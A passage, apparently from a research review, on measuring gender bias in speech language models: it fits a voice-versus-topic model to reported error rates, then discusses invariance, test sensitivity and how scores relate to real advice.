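Here v is 1 for a female voice and −1 for a male one, and c is 1 for a feminine topic, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a masculine one. The weights a and b measure how strongly the model relies on the voice and on the topic. With neutral topics, only the voice affects the answer, so GPT-4o-audio's error rate of 29 per cent gives a = ln(71/29) = 0.9. The weight b is the logarithm of the odds ratio per step, ln(21.9) = 3.1. When voice and topic conflict, the voice contributes 0.9 towards the right answer and the topic 3.1 towards the wrong one. The predicted error rate is therefore 90 per cent when they conflict and 2 per cent when they agree, and both figures match the results.

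For Gemini 2.5 Live, a is 3.5 and b is 3.2. The two cues nearly cancel out when they conflict, and the formula gives an error rate of 43 per cent, close to the observed average of 42 per cent. Gemini therefore relies on the topic about as much as GPT-4o-audio does, but far more on the voice. This would explain why the Gemini models had high voice scores on everyday speech and GPT-4o-audio had a low one, although the two studies used different Gemini versions.

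The odds ratios come from the same answers, so the close match is not an independent test. The formula also overestimates the conflict errors of two models, giving 39 per cent for Kimi-Audio, where the observed rate was 18 per cent, and 55 per cent for Step-Audio-2-mini, where it was 30 per cent. It does not account for a model's default gender. Kimi-Audio, for example, mostly wrote "she" in its English summaries whatever the topic.

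A model that ignored the voice completely would still have a low error rate on matching clips, such as the 2 per cent figure, because the topic alone gives the right answer. The low rates therefore do not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models could hear the speaker's gender and that the topic overrode it. Neutral passages are a better check. On those, Gemini clearly recognised the voices, GPT-4o-audio did so moderately well, and GLM-4-Voice was close to guessing.

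GPT-4o-audio declined to name anyone's gender in Holtermann and colleagues' test, but it answered most of Liu and colleagues' questions, which required one-word answers. A safeguard that discourages the model from using the speaker's voice could explain both its low voice score and its reliance on the topic. If so, the safeguard against stereotyping by voice makes stereotyping by topic more visible. Neither study tested this explanation, and they may have used different versions of the model.

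Speech translation involves a similar competition, because many languages mark the speaker's gender where English doesn't. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) separated the preference of a system's internal language model from the effect of the audio. In systems of one design, the internal model's preference for masculine forms was 0.74 to 0.81, although only 0.68 to 0.71 of the forms in the training data were masculine. Systems of another design had a weaker masculine preference but relied on it more and used the audio less. The strength of a text preference therefore doesn't show how much it will affect the system's output for speech.

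### What a fair comparison requires

Measurement invariance would mean that equal scores in text and speech represent equal amounts of bias. Sühr and colleagues also describe a weaker condition called metric invariance. In a simple model of a score,

X = τ + λξ + ε

ξ is the true amount of bias, λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of bias, τ is the score when there is no bias, and ε is noise. Metric invariance requires λ to be the same in both settings but allows τ to differ. If it held for text and speech, a researcher could compare differences between models within each modality but not the scores themselves. A text score of 0.2 and a speech score of 0.3 might then represent the same amount of bias. The reversal of GPT-4o-audio's rank is a warning that even this weaker condition can fail.

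Comparing bias in text and speech requires gender cues of equal strength. Stating the speaker's gender in both conditions achieves this, but the comparison then no longer tests how the model reacts to a voice. Another option is to measure how often the model identifies each name and each voice as female, then compare names and voices with the same rate. If the bias still differs, unequal recognition can't be the reason, so the model must be using the two cues differently.

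Comparing a text score with a speech score also requires both tests to measure the same association in the same kind of task. A WEAT score for careers and a SpEAT score for pleasantness measure different associations. VoiceBBQ keeps BBQ's questions, but its speaker only describes other people, so it can't replace a test of how the model treats the speaker. Even within speech, a model could do well on one of the two main experiments and badly on the other, because one tests which occupation the model infers from gender and the other tests which gender it infers from the topic.

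Researchers also need evidence that each test can detect a bias of known size. Kumar checked this for translated text by artificially raising the probability of the stereotypical answer. With about 360 items, the procedure detected a shift of 0.06 in 94 per cent of runs, 0.04 in 70 per cent and 0.02 in only 19 per cent, so a finding of "no difference" from that test is weak evidence against a small shift. When Kumar reintroduced common labelling mistakes into the analysis, the real differences between languages disappeared.

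For speech, the models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues trained to give stereotypical answers could serve the same purpose. If a speech test gave such a model a neutral score, the test would either be insensitive or measure something that the training hadn't changed. Either way, its neutral scores for other models wouldn't show that those models are fair.

It also helps to know how much irrelevant changes to the test affect a score. Kumar reworded the English items and found that a model's average score typically changed by about 0.008, so a gap of that size between two languages would mean little. The equivalent test for speech is to have a different woman say the same words. A difference between text and speech scores should be larger than the differences among voices of the same gender before it is treated as meaningful.

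Finally, the scores have to agree with behaviour in the intended use, separately for text and for speech. For a voice assistant that gives career advice, this means collecting each model's advice to many female and male speakers and checking whether models with higher bias scores give more unequal advice. Open-ended tests such as the one by Lin and colleagues could provide the data on behaviour. The comparison would need more than a handful of models, because two unrelated rankings of four models agree completely by chance one time in 24.
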